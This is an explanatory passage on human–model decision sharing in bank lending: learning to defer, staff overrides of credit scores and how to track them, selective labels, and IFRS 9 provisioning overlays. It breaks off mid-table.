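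A fixed price treats the person as equally good at every case. Madras and colleagues replaced it with the loss from the person's own decision, and called the result learning to defer:

```
(1 − r(x)) × loss from the model  +  r(x) × loss from the person
```

*Predict Responsibly: Improving Fairness and Accuracy by Learning to Defer* proves that learning to defer reduces to the reject option when the person's loss is the same on every case. It also tests systems trained to work with three simulated decision-makers, one accurate and with extra information, one heavily biased and one inconsistent. Learning to defer made the combined decisions more accurate or less biased than rejection did, partly because the system could avoid sending cases from a particular group to a decision-maker who treated that group badly.

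Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the theory for a person who is simply right or wrong. If m is the person's decision, the system minimises the average of

```
(1 − r(x)) × [h(x) ≠ y]  +  r(x) × [m ≠ y]
```

The best policy is to refer a case when the person is at least as likely as the model to be right, given the data on that case. To account for the cost of the person's time, the bank can require the person's chance of being right to exceed the model's by at least a set margin.

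This expression is hard to minimise directly, because a small change in the model usually changes no decisions but occasionally flips one. Mozannar and Sontag instead treat "refer" as one more possible answer alongside the real outcomes. For each past case, training raises the system's probability for the true outcome. If the person got that case right, training also raises the probability of "refer". Mozannar and Sontag proved that the ideal solution to this easier problem produces the best referral policy.

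Lenders cannot use the accuracy version unchanged. The prediction that B will repay is right 88% of the time, so the system would approve B unless an officer were right at least as often. But a bank that approved a hundred applicants like B would earn £52,800 from the 88 who repaid and lose £64,800 on the 12 who defaulted, a net loss of £12,000.

The bank has to compare referral with an automatic decision in terms of money. If a is the chance that the officer approves someone who would default, and d the chance that the officer declines someone who would repay, the expected loss from a referral, in pounds, is 5,400 × p × a + 600 × (1 − p) × d + 50. Referring B to the officer who approved 18 of B's 88 good lookalikes and one of the 12 bad ones has an expected loss of £524, including the cost of the review. Declining B automatically has an expected loss of £528, which is £4 more.

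Researchers disagree about whether to train the model and the referral policy together. Mozannar and Sontag show how separate training can fail. In their example there are two groups of people, and the expert judges the larger group perfectly. A model too simple to fit both groups fits neither when it is trained on everyone. A better system refers the larger group to the expert and fits the model to the smaller one.

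Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that a system whose model specialises in the easy cases depends on experts being available. Such a model will be bad at the hard cases, and when half the reviewers are off sick it has to decide those too. Because a bank's staffing changes from week to week, this is a strong argument for a model that can handle every case reasonably well.

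### When there are too few reviewers

A bank usually has a fixed team of officers, so it can't always buy another review for the £50 used to calculate the referral band. Suppose officers capture 20% of the value of perfect information, so that the band runs from 4.6% to 58.3%, but the team can handle only a third of the applications in it. The bank should narrow the band until the team can handle every case in it, keeping those nearest 10%, where a review is worth most. If the least valuable of the remaining reviews is worth £90, the bank should set the band as if every review cost £90, because each one takes time the team could spend on another case. The band then runs from 8.3% to 25%.

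Choosing which cases to send to a person is harder when reviewers differ in skill. If one analyst is the best at every type of case, a policy that looks at each case separately will send that analyst the entire workload. Most early work on learning to defer ignored this problem and also assumed that every expert had judged every past case, whereas in a bank one person usually decides each file.

The FiFAR dataset lets researchers test systems under more realistic limits. It starts from a million bank account applications, which software generated from anonymised real ones, and about 1% are fraudulent. Alves and colleagues added 50 simulated analysts, whose chance of error varies with the application's features. Some are strongly influenced by the model's score, some look at only a few features, and some are more likely to reject older customers by mistake. Together, the analysts could review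 at most 20% or 50% of each batch of applications, and in some tests half of them were absent.

One study compared three referral methods across 300 scenarios. The simplest declined the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, sent the next highest to randomly chosen analysts until no analyst had time left, and accepted the rest. The other two also predicted each analyst's errors in order to match cases to analysts.

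With mixed teams, simple referral did best. Each missed fraud counted as one and each wrongly rejected customer as about a twentieth, so lower scores are better. The model alone scored 918, simple referral between 746 and 768, and the two matching methods between 765 and 790. The researchers suggest that matching did worse because the training data contained too few frauds to show which analysts were good at catching them. Matching did better than simple referral when the analysts were easier to predict. With a team that mostly followed the model's score and could review half of each batch, the better matching method scored about 784 and simple referral about 815.

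Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) built a system called DeCCaF and tested it on the same kind of applications. One model estimates the chance of fraud, and another estimates whether a given analyst would judge a given case correctly. The second model learns from the whole team at once, so it needs only one analyst's decision per past case. Both models give more weight to expensive mistakes. A solver then assigns a whole batch of alerts together to maximise the expected number of correct decisions, weighted by cost, without exceeding any analyst's limit.

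The test used nine simulated analysts and six combinations of two alert rates with three ratios of the cost of wrongly declining an applicant to the cost of missing a fraud. Each combination had 25 variations. The table gives the results at the middle cost ratio, 0.057.

| Who decides the alerts | Cost per 100 alerts when 5% of honest applicants trigger one | Cost per 100 alerts when 15% do |
|---|---|---|
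| Nobody, since the bank declines them all | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| The model alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Analysts and model, assigned at random | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| Analysts and model, assigned by an earlier deferral method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Analysts and model, assigned by DeCCaF | 3.40 | 3.19 |

Alves and colleagues report an average saving of 8.4%. DeCCaF was significantly better than the other methods in five of the six combinations. In the sixth, where wrongly declining people cost the least and there were fewer alerts, it did no better than random assignment because its estimates of who would be right were worse than guesswork.

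These results are better evidence about how to distribute cases than about whether to employ reviewers. The researchers required every simulated analyst to do better, on average, than declining all the alerts. They also gave the model and each analyst about a tenth of the alerts each, so people decided roughly nine in ten under every method of distributing them. The researchers did not include the cost of the analysts' time, so a bank cannot tell from the results whether the savings would cover their salaries.

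Both studies used only simulated analysts. The FiFAR paper identified only two suitable public datasets with several real experts, one of 4,374 chest X-rays and the other of 1,471 tweets. Simulated analysts make errors according to a formula, and a system that learns the formula may predict real analysts' errors less accurately.

A system that sends each case to the most suitable analyst makes the analysts harder to compare, because the best one may get the hardest cases and end up with the worst record. Alves, Leitão and colleagues suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases. A bank could use those to judge its staff fairly and to notice when their performance changes.

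### When the cases or the reviewers change

Learning to defer depends on past data about both the model and the people, so it can go wrong when new applications differ from that data. In the thesis *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson (2024) tested this by adding random noise to a fifth of the applications in a fraud dataset. The test covered 500 scenarios, again with simulated reviewers, in teams of one to five.

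In this comparison, simple rejection sent people the cases that looked least like the system's training data, without predicting whether people would do better on them. Learning to defer beat simple rejection about 94% of the time when there was little noise and enough capacity to refer 40% or 50% of the alerts. With medium or high noise, rejection did better about 78% of the time.

Pearson then combined rejection and learning to defer using conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of plausible outcomes instead of a single one. If the set contains both "fraud" and "honest", the case is ambiguous, and if it is empty, the case resembles neither kind in the training data. The combined system sends cases with an empty set to people and uses learning to defer for the rest. In the high-noise test, the cost of mistakes per 100 alerts was 4.83 with the combined system, 5.75 with rejection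 and 5.89 with learning to defer. When the noise affected only numerical features, the combined system and learning to defer were nearly equal, at 5.06 and 5.07.

In the journal paper that developed from this work, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue that a system should switch referral policies according to how unfamiliar a case is. A lender would use a band or learned deferral for ordinary applicants, and a separate route for a kind of business that nobody at the bank has lent to before. The separate route is useful only if reviewers judge unfamiliar cases better than the model does, which tests with simulated reviewers cannot establish.

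Other researchers avoid modelling the reviewers. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction to choose among several experts without training on their decisions, so a bank would not have to retrain the system each time someone left. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared learned deferral with referral based on the model's own uncertainty, using a large set of eye-disease data that included unfamiliar cases, and found uncertainty a promising basis for referral. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) keeps learned deferral but reduces the number of expert judgements needed for training.

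Reviewers' accuracy can also change during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person's accuracy as varying with the work they have already done, so the same case might go to a person at nine in the morning but stay with the model at five in the afternoon. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, 2026) addresses experts whose availability and reliability change over time. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) estimates each reviewer's ability while the work is under way, subject to long-run limits on how much each can do.

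A referral band set when the queue is short will be too wide when the queue is long. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), referred cases wait for an expert, so referring another case becomes less worthwhile as the queue grows. The system also learns the right answer only once an expert has dealt with the case. A loan applicant can wait a day, though some will go to another lender, but an instant payment can be held only briefly. *PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud on such payments with a limited number of analysts, and a payment goes through if none of them reaches the alert before the permitted hold runs out.

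### When a person and a model know different things

Learning to defer normally assumes that the person decides without seeing the model's result. In many banks the officer sees it and may change their mind. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses when seeing the model's result helps. It uses the term complementarity for cases where a person who sees the result does better than either the person or the model alone.

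In this theory, the person and the model each draw on part of a common pool of evidence. The overlap, λ, is the share of the model's evidence that the person already has. It is 0 when all of the model's evidence is new to the person and 1 when none of it is. A person who combined the two sources perfectly would not do worse for seeing the model's result, since they could ignore it.

People often treat sources of information as independent when they are not, which economists call correlation neglect. Suppose a model puts an applicant's odds of default at 1 to 24 before it counts a missed payment, which doubles the odds to 1 to 12, a PD of 7.7%. A policy rule refers the applicant to an officer, who sees that PD, notices the missed payment in the file and doubles the odds again to 1 to 6, a PD of 14.3%. If the cut-off is 10%, the officer declines a loan that the bank should have made.

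Amin and colleagues measure the quality of evidence by its precision, the inverse of its variance. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the person's own evidence and τ_A that of the model's. With T as the sum of all three, the average squared errors are:

```
Person alone:                          1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)
Model alone:                           1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)
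Person with model, ignoring overlap:   1 / T  +  2λτ_A / T²
```

The last term is the penalty for overlap. Putting in τ₀ = 1, τ_H = 1 and τ_A = 0.5, a model with half the precision of the person, gives these errors:

| Overlap | Person alone | Model alone | Both, combined perfectly | Both, ignoring overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.430 | 0.432 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.493 | 0.528 |

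When 20% of the evidence used by a weak model and a better-informed person overlaps, the model helps the person, and correlation neglect (treating the shared evidence as if it were independent) does almost no harm. At 80% overlap, the model could still help a little, but the person counts so much evidence twice that they would do better not to see the model's result.

When overlap is below one half, even a weak model helps. Above one half, the model helps only if its precision exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1). At 80% overlap this threshold is 1.2, and a model that exceeds it is more precise than the person and does better alone. Complementarity is impossible once λ exceeds 1/2 + τ_H/(2(τ₀ + τ_H)), which is 75% with these numbers.

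If the model keeps improving and the person keeps ignoring the overlap, the model alone eventually makes better decisions than the person using it, however small the overlap. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is then inevitable, but only because they assume that people never learn to use the model better. A person who combined the evidence perfectly would always add something if they had any evidence of their own, though not necessarily enough to justify the review. The theory also assumes that people know exactly how reliable each source is, and it ignores the time they spend. Amin and colleagues have not yet measured overlap in any real occupation, including lending.

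Even so, the theory suggests choosing reviewers whose information overlaps little with the model's. The overlap is near 100% for an officer who rereads the credit report behind the PD, and much lower for one who telephones the applicant. A bank could list the model's inputs next to the PD so that the officer knows not to count them again. It could also withhold the PD until the officer has recorded a view, and then combine the two by formula.

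## When may staff overturn the model's result on a single case?

An override reverses a result the system has already produced, whereas a referred case reaches staff undecided. Staff make a low-side override when they approve an applicant who failed the cut-off, and a high-side override when they decline one who passed.

The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin for national banks in the United States, sorts overrides by reason. Informational overrides rest on facts that are missing from the model or rare in its data, such as large deposits at the bank. Intuitive overrides rest on gut feeling. Policy overrides follow special rules that management has set for certain kinds of application.

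The last kind differs from the other two because nobody judges the individual case. For example, a bank may approve any newly qualified doctor with a signed hospital contract, whatever the score. The employee who processes the application makes the exception because the bank's policy requires it. The bank should count these cases separately from officers' own overrides, so that it can tell whether frequent defaults mean it needs to change the rule or review an officer's decisions.

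Bankers also use "exception" for a loan that breaks the bank's policy. The OCC's *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026), a booklet for bank examiners, uses "underwriting exception" for any loan approved outside the bank's standards, including its limits on debt, loan length and credit score. An applicant can therefore pass the score cut-off and still need an exception because her debts are too high.

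### Good and bad reasons

The simplest good reason for an override is relevant information that the model lacks, such as the electrician's broken wrist. Ten years in the same job is not a good reason if the scorecard already gives points for it, because the officer would be counting it twice.

When the model's result is based on incorrect data, staff should usually get the data corrected and run the model again instead of overriding the result. For example, the credit bureau may have recorded a stranger's missed payments against the applicant. An override would get her the loan but leave the wrong probability of default in the bank's systems, where it could affect her credit limit and the bank's provisions.

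Staff may overturn the model's result when the case lies outside what the model was built for. The OCC gave the example of a lender that scores applicants for $1 million loans with a model developed for business loans below $250,000. The score is then weak evidence for either approving or refusing the loan, so somebody should assess the loan from the beginning.

Overturning the model's result on a gut feeling is harder to defend. The officer may be reacting to something real, such as an odd typeface on a payslip, and can then check the payslip and record what they find. If they find nothing to record, a second person has nothing to review, and the bank can't learn which feelings were worth acting on.

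### Reasons, signatures and records

A bank that allows overrides usually asks staff to write down the reason and choose a reason code, a short label that lets software group similar cases. A simple set might look like this:

| Reason code | Evidence in the file | What the bank does if the code keeps appearing |
|---|---|---|
| Information the model lacks | Signed contracts, savings statements | Tests the information as a new input |
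| Data error | The corrected record | Fixes the source of the data |
| Outside the model's design | A description of the product or business | Creates a separate route for such cases |
| Other | A written explanation | Splits the code into more precise ones |

Banks need to watch how often staff give "other" or "miscellaneous" as the reason for an override. The OCC's *Fair Lending*, a booklet on discrimination for examiners, lists frequent use of these codes as a warning sign that staff have too much discretion. Another warning sign is a long list of grounds for an override with no guidance on which matter most.

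The bank also has to decide who may approve an override. One person can act quickly and is clearly responsible, but may lack the knowledge or honesty the job requires. A committee can pool its knowledge, but it is slower and its members may not feel individually responsible. The OCC lists exceptions to policy among the reasons a loan may need a more senior approver, so approval limits can be lower for overrides than for ordinary loans. For example, a branch manager who may approve £20,000 alone might need a credit officer's signature if the applicant failed the cut-off. The second signature is most useful if the credit officer has no sales target.

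Finally, the bank tracks what happens to the loans. The OCC's *Retail Lending*, another examiners' booklet, rates this work satisfactory if the bank approves and reports significant exceptions individually but does little analysis of the total. It rates the work strong only if the bank also tracks exceptions in aggregate. Fifty overrides can each look sensible but together make lending looser than the directors agreed to.

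### Two override rates

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan. The bank has a single cut-off and no referral band.

| | Approved | Declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the cut-off | 7,600 | 400 | 8,000 |
| Failed the cut-off | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| Total | 7,700 | 2,300 | 10,000 |

The OCC recommended dividing each kind of override by the number of applicants who could have received it:

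```
Low-side rate:   100 approved / 2,000 who failed  =  5%
High-side rate:  400 declined / 8,000 who passed  =  5%
```

The rates are equal, although staff used overrides to reject four times as many people as they approved. Other denominators give very different figures, so an override rate means little unless the bank states which one it used. The 100 low-side overrides are 1% of all applicants and 1.3% of approved loans. The 400 high-side overrides, in which staff rejected applicants with good enough scores, are 17% of all rejections.

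The numerator can also be too high. If 150 of the 400 declined applicants broke a fixed limit on debt, no officer exercised judgement in their cases. *Fair Lending* counts a refusal as a high-side override only if the applicant met the score and every other systematically applied criterion. That leaves 250 overrides, a rate of 3.1%.

Some banks sent everyone in a referral band, with scores between 190 and 210, to an analyst and left these cases out of their override figures. The OCC thought this inappropriate and wanted banks to measure overrides from the upper score, 210, so that an approval at 200 counted as a low-side override. If another 1,000 applicants fell in such a band and analysts approved 600 of them, the low-side rate would rise from 100/2,000, or 5%, to 700/3,000, or 23%. It is clearer to report the referred cases separately, since the bank had asked analysts to decide them and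 had not already made a decision for them to overturn. But the OCC was right that a bank should examine the band, because its staff make most of their judgements there.

### Checking the loans that staff let in

The bank can see whether the 100 borrowers it approved through low-side overrides repaid. Suppose the cut-off is a PD of 10% and these borrowers had an average PD of 15%. As in the calculation of the referral band, the bank earns £600 on a good loan and loses £5,400 on a bad one. It compares the 100 borrowers with the 500 approved borrowers whose PD was just below the cut-off, 45 of whom (9%) defaulted.

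| Defaults among the 100 overrides | What it suggests | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Staff found people as safe as those who just passed | £6,000 gain |
| 15 | Staff did no better than picking at random from people with the same PDs | £30,000 loss |
| 20 | Staff picked worse risks than the model expected | £60,000 loss |

Comparing the default rate on overrides with the 15% that the model predicted shows whether staff added any information, and comparing it with the 9% among borrowers who just passed shows whether the overrides met the bank's ordinary standard. If the rate on overrides were 12%, staff would have added information but still lost the bank money.

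A hundred loans is a small sample. If staff had no skill, they would still see nine or fewer defaults about one time in eighteen. The bank also needs to wait before judging the results, since according to the OCC a borrower's quality may not become apparent for 18 to 24 months. The bank should compare loans of the same age and on similar terms. If staff halved the amount or asked for a guarantor, the lower default rate may be due more to those conditions than to their choice of borrower.

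A cruder test is to look at the loans that have gone bad. Low-side overrides should be overrepresented among them, because borrowers near the cut-off should default more often than the average borrower. Compliance Action (1999), a newsletter for bank compliance staff, was therefore wrong to advise lenders that a disproportionate number of these overrides among their problem loans was "concrete evidence that the system works (and the loan officer doesn't)". If 4% of the 7,600 ordinary loans default, there are 304 bad loans, plus nine from the overrides. The overrides are then 1.3% of all loans but 2.9% of the bad ones, even though the staff did well.

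### The people staff turned away

The same check is impossible for the 400 high-side overrides because none of those applicants received a loan. This is the selective labels problem, which the computer scientist Himabindu Lakkaraju and her colleagues named in 2017. It is especially difficult here because the officers may have used information that is missing from the data.

Suppose the 400 rejected applicants had an average PD of 6%. If the model was right about them, 24 would have defaulted and 376 would have repaid, so turning them away cost the bank £96,000. If the officers had spotted real problems and 80 would have defaulted, turning them away saved the bank £240,000. The bank's records would be the same in both cases. A low default rate among the 7,600 approved loans doesn't show which is true, because it could reflect the officers' skill or a good model.

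The most direct remedy is to approve some of these applicants at random. The FDIC warns that lending to people a bank would otherwise reject, just to improve a model, would be too expensive and could do harm. The objection is weaker here because these applicants passed the cut-off. If the bank approves 40 of the 400, it can expect to gain £9,600 if the model is right, or lose £24,000 if the officers are right that a fifth would default. Forty loans are too few to distinguish a default rate of 6% from one of 10%, so the bank would have to continue the random approvals for several years. It should exclude anyone staff declined for suspected fraud or because the repayments were plainly unaffordable.

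Another remedy uses differences in how strict officers are. Suppose a bank randomly assigns 10,000 applicants who passed the cut-off to each of two groups of officers.

| | Approved | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient officers | 9,800 | 620 |
| Strict officers | 9,000 | 500 |
| Difference | 800 | 120 |

The lenient officers approved 800 more people and had 120 more defaults, so the extra borrowers defaulted at a rate of about 15%. The bank breaks even at 10%, so the strict officers were right to refuse them. The typical chance error in the 15% is about four percentage points, even with 20,000 applicants. The method also assumes that the strict officers would refuse everyone the lenient ones refuse, and it can't estimate the default rate of the 200 people the lenient officers turned down.

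A bank can also ask a credit bureau whether applicants the bank refused later repaid loans from other lenders. This costs little, but the other loans may have been smaller or more expensive, and the bank still can't learn whether applicants refused by every lender would have repaid.

### From the 1997 warning to its withdrawal

In 1997 the OCC told banks that its examiners had found problems with banks' use of scoring models, including inconsistency and excessive overrides. It argued that too many overrides negate the use of a model. It told each bank to set its own maximum, because a reasonable rate depends on the product and on whether the bank uses the model to make the decision or only to inform it. It accepted that overrides might rise for a time while a bank moved from human judgement to an automated system.

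In an interview reported in American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models*, Wayne Rushton, the OCC official who signed the bulletin, said frequent overrides also create a risk that a bank will not apply its criteria uniformly. He did not object to a bank expanding a particular kind of lending, so long as it made its overrides on a fair and equal basis.

In December 1999 a reader asked the newsletter Compliance Action whether examiners looked for discrimination when a lender overrode more than 10% of scores. The newsletter replied that this was the "word on the street", at least about the OCC, but that the examination procedures contained no such rule. It suggested that lenders start an audit when the override rate reached 5%, or sooner, and look for patterns by branch and by loan officer.

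Nobody in the exchange said what the 10% was a percentage of, which makes the convention hard to apply. In the example above, 10% of the applicants who failed the cut-off would be 200 low-side overrides, while 10% of all applicants would be 1,000, or half of everyone who failed. The 10% figure is better treated as a reason to investigate than as a limit supported by evidence.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 1997 bulletin and its appendix on 17 April 2026, along with the main US guidance on models from 2011. The replacement, which the OCC issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, is much shorter. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), it omits the earlier guidance's detailed discussion of override analysis.

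In its July 2026 lending booklet, the OCC, an American bank supervisor, still describes sound practice as justifying, approving and tracking exceptions, and periodically comparing loans that have them with loans that do not. It tells examiners not to criticise a loan merely because it has an exception, and adds that a bank with no exceptions may have a policy that is too broad. A bank can also keep using the 1997 formulas, which are as useful as they were before the withdrawal.

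### Overrides of ratings in Europe

In the European rules, an override usually concerns a borrower's rating. With their supervisor's permission, banks may use their own estimates of the probability of default (PD) to calculate how much capital they need against unexpected losses. They place each borrower in a grade with its own PD. If an analyst moves a company from a grade with a PD of 2% to one with a PD of 1%, the bank generally needs less capital for the loan at once, before anyone knows whether the analyst was right. Banks therefore have a motive to move borrowers to grades with lower PDs.

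Article 172 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires these banks to document when staff may override the inputs or outputs of the rating process and who may approve it. They must record each override and the person responsible. They must also analyse how the overridden loans perform, broken down by the person who made the override. These requirements are more specific than the 1997 US bulletin, which asked banks to track overrides by reason.

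Article 174 of the European rules requires a bank that assigns grades with a statistical model to complement the model with human judgement and oversight. The bank must document how it combines the two, and staff must take into account relevant information that the model leaves out. A bank therefore could not comply by banning overrides altogether.

The EBA's 2017 guidelines on estimating PDs and losses also require each bank to set a maximum acceptable override rate for each rating model and to act when staff exceed it. The bank also compares the model's accuracy before and after overrides. If the original grades separated defaulters from other borrowers better than the final grades did, staff were making the ratings worse. The European Central Bank (ECB) explains how it interprets the rules on ratings in its guide to internal models, and it collects override figures in the banks' yearly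 validation reports.

Selective labels, which arise because a bank sees outcomes only for the loans it makes, distort this comparison less than one between approved and declined applicants. When an analyst downgrades an existing borrower, the loan usually stays in place, so the bank later learns whether the borrower defaulted and can check downgrades as well as upgrades. But if a downgrade leads the bank to refuse a new loan, it can't observe whether the borrower would have defaulted on it.

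### How much discretion to allow

One argument for tight limits on overrides is consistency. Two applicants with the same finances should not get different answers because one met a more generous officer, and unequal use of overrides can amount to illegal discrimination. Limits also protect the model. The FDIC warns that overrides can seriously compromise both a model's results and its later validation.

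Suppose 1,000 applicants have a PD of 6%, so that 60 would default. Officers decline 50 of them, including 20 who would have defaulted. Of the 950 who get loans, 40 default, or 4.2%. A modeller who sees only those loans may conclude that the model is too pessimistic and lower the PD to 4.2%, when the rate is lower because the officers screened out some of the defaulters. If the bank then trusts the new figure and stops the officers' reviews to save money, the default rate returns to 6%.

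The case for wider discretion is that a model can only use the facts it receives. A lender that never departs from the score will refuse the couple waiting ten months for a pension, and it will approve an applicant who mentions by phone that his employer is closing. As the OCC acknowledges, loans with properly justified exceptions often carry acceptable risk. A fixed limit on overrides can also produce arbitrary results. If a bank allows 100 low-side overrides a year and reaches the limit in October, an applicant with an excellent case in November has to wait or go elsewhere.

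The disagreement is largely about whether staff have useful information that the model lacks, and the answer may differ between approving applicants who score below the cutoff (low-side overrides) and refusing applicants who score above it. A bank can give an officer more freedom to approve after a run of low-side overrides has performed well. It has no comparable record for refusals, so it makes sense to demand stronger written reasons for those. In practice a bank may be tempted to be stricter about approvals instead, since only bad approvals show up as losses.

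### What the next model can learn

Overrides can show modellers what the current model is missing. The OCC told banks to monitor override levels partly for this reason. The 2026 guidance does not mention overrides, but the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* treats feedback from a model's users as useful for future development.

Suppose staff justified 40 of the 100 low-side overrides by noting that the applicant had savings worth six months' income. If only two of those 40 borrowers default, savings may predict repayment, but the evidence is weak because staff chose the 40 and may have had other reasons for confidence. The bank should start recording savings for every applicant, including those who pass easily. After about two years, it can test whether savings predict repayment among borrowers who are otherwise alike.

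The modellers also need to know which old loans were overrides. The 100 borrowers staff approved are not typical of the 2,000 who failed the cut-off. If only nine of them default, a model that treats them as typical will underestimate the risk of lending to people with low scores. Modellers can mark these loans and check how much the results change without them. They need to mark the 400 high-side refusals too, because officers turned those applicants down for reasons the score may not include.

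If savings predict repayment, the bank adds them to the model and tests the new version on loans that weren't used to build it. It should then stop accepting savings as a reason for an override, so that they aren't counted twice.

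## When do banks adjust a model's results for a whole portfolio?

Banks use overlays, which adjust a model's results for a whole portfolio or segment, mainly when they calculate provisions for bad loans. An overlay that increases provisions reduces that year's profit by the same amount.

### How a bank calculates expected losses

The basic calculation multiplies three numbers:

```
Expected credit loss = PD × loss given default × exposure
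```

Loss given default is the share of the debt that the bank fails to recover after a default. Exposure is the amount the borrower owes at the time of default. Suppose a bank has lent £500 million to businesses with an average PD of 2% over the next year, and it expects to lose 40% of the debt when one defaults. Its expected loss is £500 million × 0.02 × 0.4, or £4 million.

The bank's experts think high gas prices will hurt one sector, which owes £100 million of the total, so they raise its PD from the model's 2% to 5%. This increases the sector's expected loss from £0.8 million to £2 million, and the bank sets aside an extra £1.2 million, for a total of £5.2 million.

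Accounting rules have not always allowed this. Banks using the old international standard, IAS 39, generally waited for evidence that a loss had already occurred, such as missed payments. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics said this had made provisions too small and too late. IFRS 9, which replaced IAS 39 in 2018, requires banks to estimate future losses using all reasonable and supportable information, including forecasts. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2023), which monitors threats to the EU's whole financial system, notes that this requires considerable sophistication because banks must average their estimated losses over several economic scenarios and often lack the data.

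The 2% in the example might be an average of this kind, with a PD of 1.2% in a good economy (weighted 20%), 1.6% in the central forecast (50%) and 3.2% in a downturn (30%). A bank that used only the central forecast would set aside £3.2 million instead of £4 million. *Financial reporting of European banks* (2026), a study of 26 large banks by the accountancy firm Forvis Mazars, found that 12 used three scenarios at the end of 2025, ten used four and one used 50.

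IFRS 9 also sorts loans into three stages. For a Stage 1 loan, the bank provides for defaults in the next 12 months. If the risk has risen significantly since the bank made the loan, the loan moves to Stage 2, and the bank provides for defaults over its remaining life. Stage 3 is for loans that have already gone bad. Bankers call the loans in the first two stages performing loans.

American banks follow a different standard, current expected credit losses (CECL), which has no stages. A bank provides for losses over a loan's whole life from the day it makes the loan. If the £500 million has four years to run and the PD is 2% in each year, about 7.8% of the borrowers will default. Ignoring early repayments and discounting, the provision would be £15.5 million, compared with £4 million in Stage 1. American banks also use judgement to adjust their models, and usually call the changes qualitative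 adjustments.

### Before, inside or after the model

The experts could get their view of the gas-hit sector into the accounts in three ways.

| Where the change is | What the bank does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Raises the forecast of energy prices | The model recalculates every loan that depends on the forecast |
| Inside the model | Sets the sector's PD to 5% | The model itself returns £5.2 million and can move loans to Stage 2 |
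| After the model | Leaves the model's £4 million alone and adds £1.2 million | The total is £5.2 million, but each loan keeps its old PD |

The ECB's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024), a review of provisions at 51 banks, calls the first two in-model adjustments and only the third an overlay. British supervisors use the term post-model adjustments, which the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 expected credit losses (ECL)* (2025) defines to include overlays, model overrides and any other adjustment to a model's output. Euro-area and British figures may therefore not cover the same adjustments.

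Changing an input works only if the model responds to it correctly. Many banks use models that link defaults to GDP, and the ECB considers these too crude for new risks. A trade war might leave GDP unchanged but bankrupt a bank's exporting customers, and a model based only on GDP would not predict those defaults. A bank can change the model itself for one sector, but it then has to retest a system that may feed several reports. An overlay is quicker, and anyone reading the accounts can see how much of the provision came from judgement.

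An overlay can leave loans in the wrong stage. Suppose the sector's loans have four years to run, with a PD of 5% this year and 2% in each later year. About 10.6% of the borrowers will default over the four years, so the bank needs a provision of £4.2 million if the loans are in Stage 2. The overlay brought the sector's provision to only £2 million, because it corrected the PD but still counted 12 months of losses.

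The ECB calls it a contradiction to treat a risk as large enough to raise provisions but ignore it when assigning stages. At the end of 2023, 49% of the banks in its review said their adjustments affected stages at least in part, up from 43% a year earlier. Banks whose adjustments did not affect stages had lower provisions relative to their loans. Some of them may have had safer borrowers, but the arithmetic above would also lead to lower provisions.

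### What prompts an overlay

The clearest case for adjusting a model's results is an event with no precedent in its data. In 2020, governments closed businesses while paying wages and guaranteeing loans. Models based on earlier recessions predicted that defaults would rise as output collapsed, but public support kept many borrowers paying. Banks had to judge how many would default once the support ended, and overlays, or adjustments to the models' results, became common.

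Other overlays correct a known defect in a model. For example, a model that puts all retailers in one group may understate the risk of furniture retailers, so the bank can add an amount for them until it builds a better model. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance on models also lists overlays as one response to a model that no longer performs as expected.

Some defects appear only in unusual conditions. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's banking supervisor, wants lenders to define the range of economic conditions in which they expect each model to be reliable, known as its operating boundaries. A modeller whose data come from years with inflation below 5% might set the boundary there. The bank would then have had reason to question the model when British inflation passed 11% in October 2022, well before any extra defaults occurred.

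Late data can also justify an overlay. A small company may file its accounts many months after its financial year ends, so a rating in April can be based on figures that predate a shock in February. This kind of overlay should last only until the new accounts come in.

Finally, banks may adjust a model's results because a risk is too new to model. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the ECB asked banks how they provided for energy shortages, broken supply chains, inflation, geopolitics and environmental damage, and later added high interest rates. Between 53% and 76% of banks used overlays at the end of 2023, depending on the risk. The share that provided for climate and environmental risks in some targeted way had risen from 16% to 55% in a year.

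Experts can estimate a PD without data on past defaults. One method the ECB recommends is to change the figures in borrowers' accounts and see how their ratings change. Take a manufacturer with an operating profit of £800,000, interest payments of £400,000 and an energy bill of £1 million. Its profit covers its interest twice over. If energy costs rise by half and it can't pass the increase on to customers, its profit falls to £300,000, which no longer covers the interest. The bank puts the new figures into its rating model, repeats this for every borrower in the sector and averages the PDs. Other people can then check the calculation behind the 5%, including the assumption about passing on costs.

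### From proposal to removal

Banks divide the work in different ways. In an invented but plausible arrangement, the gas-price overlay goes through these steps:

| Step | Who does it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Credit risk staff and lenders who know the sector | They write down the reason for the 5% and the calculation behind it |
| Challenge | Finance staff and model validators who had no part in the proposal | They look for errors, weak assumptions and double counting |
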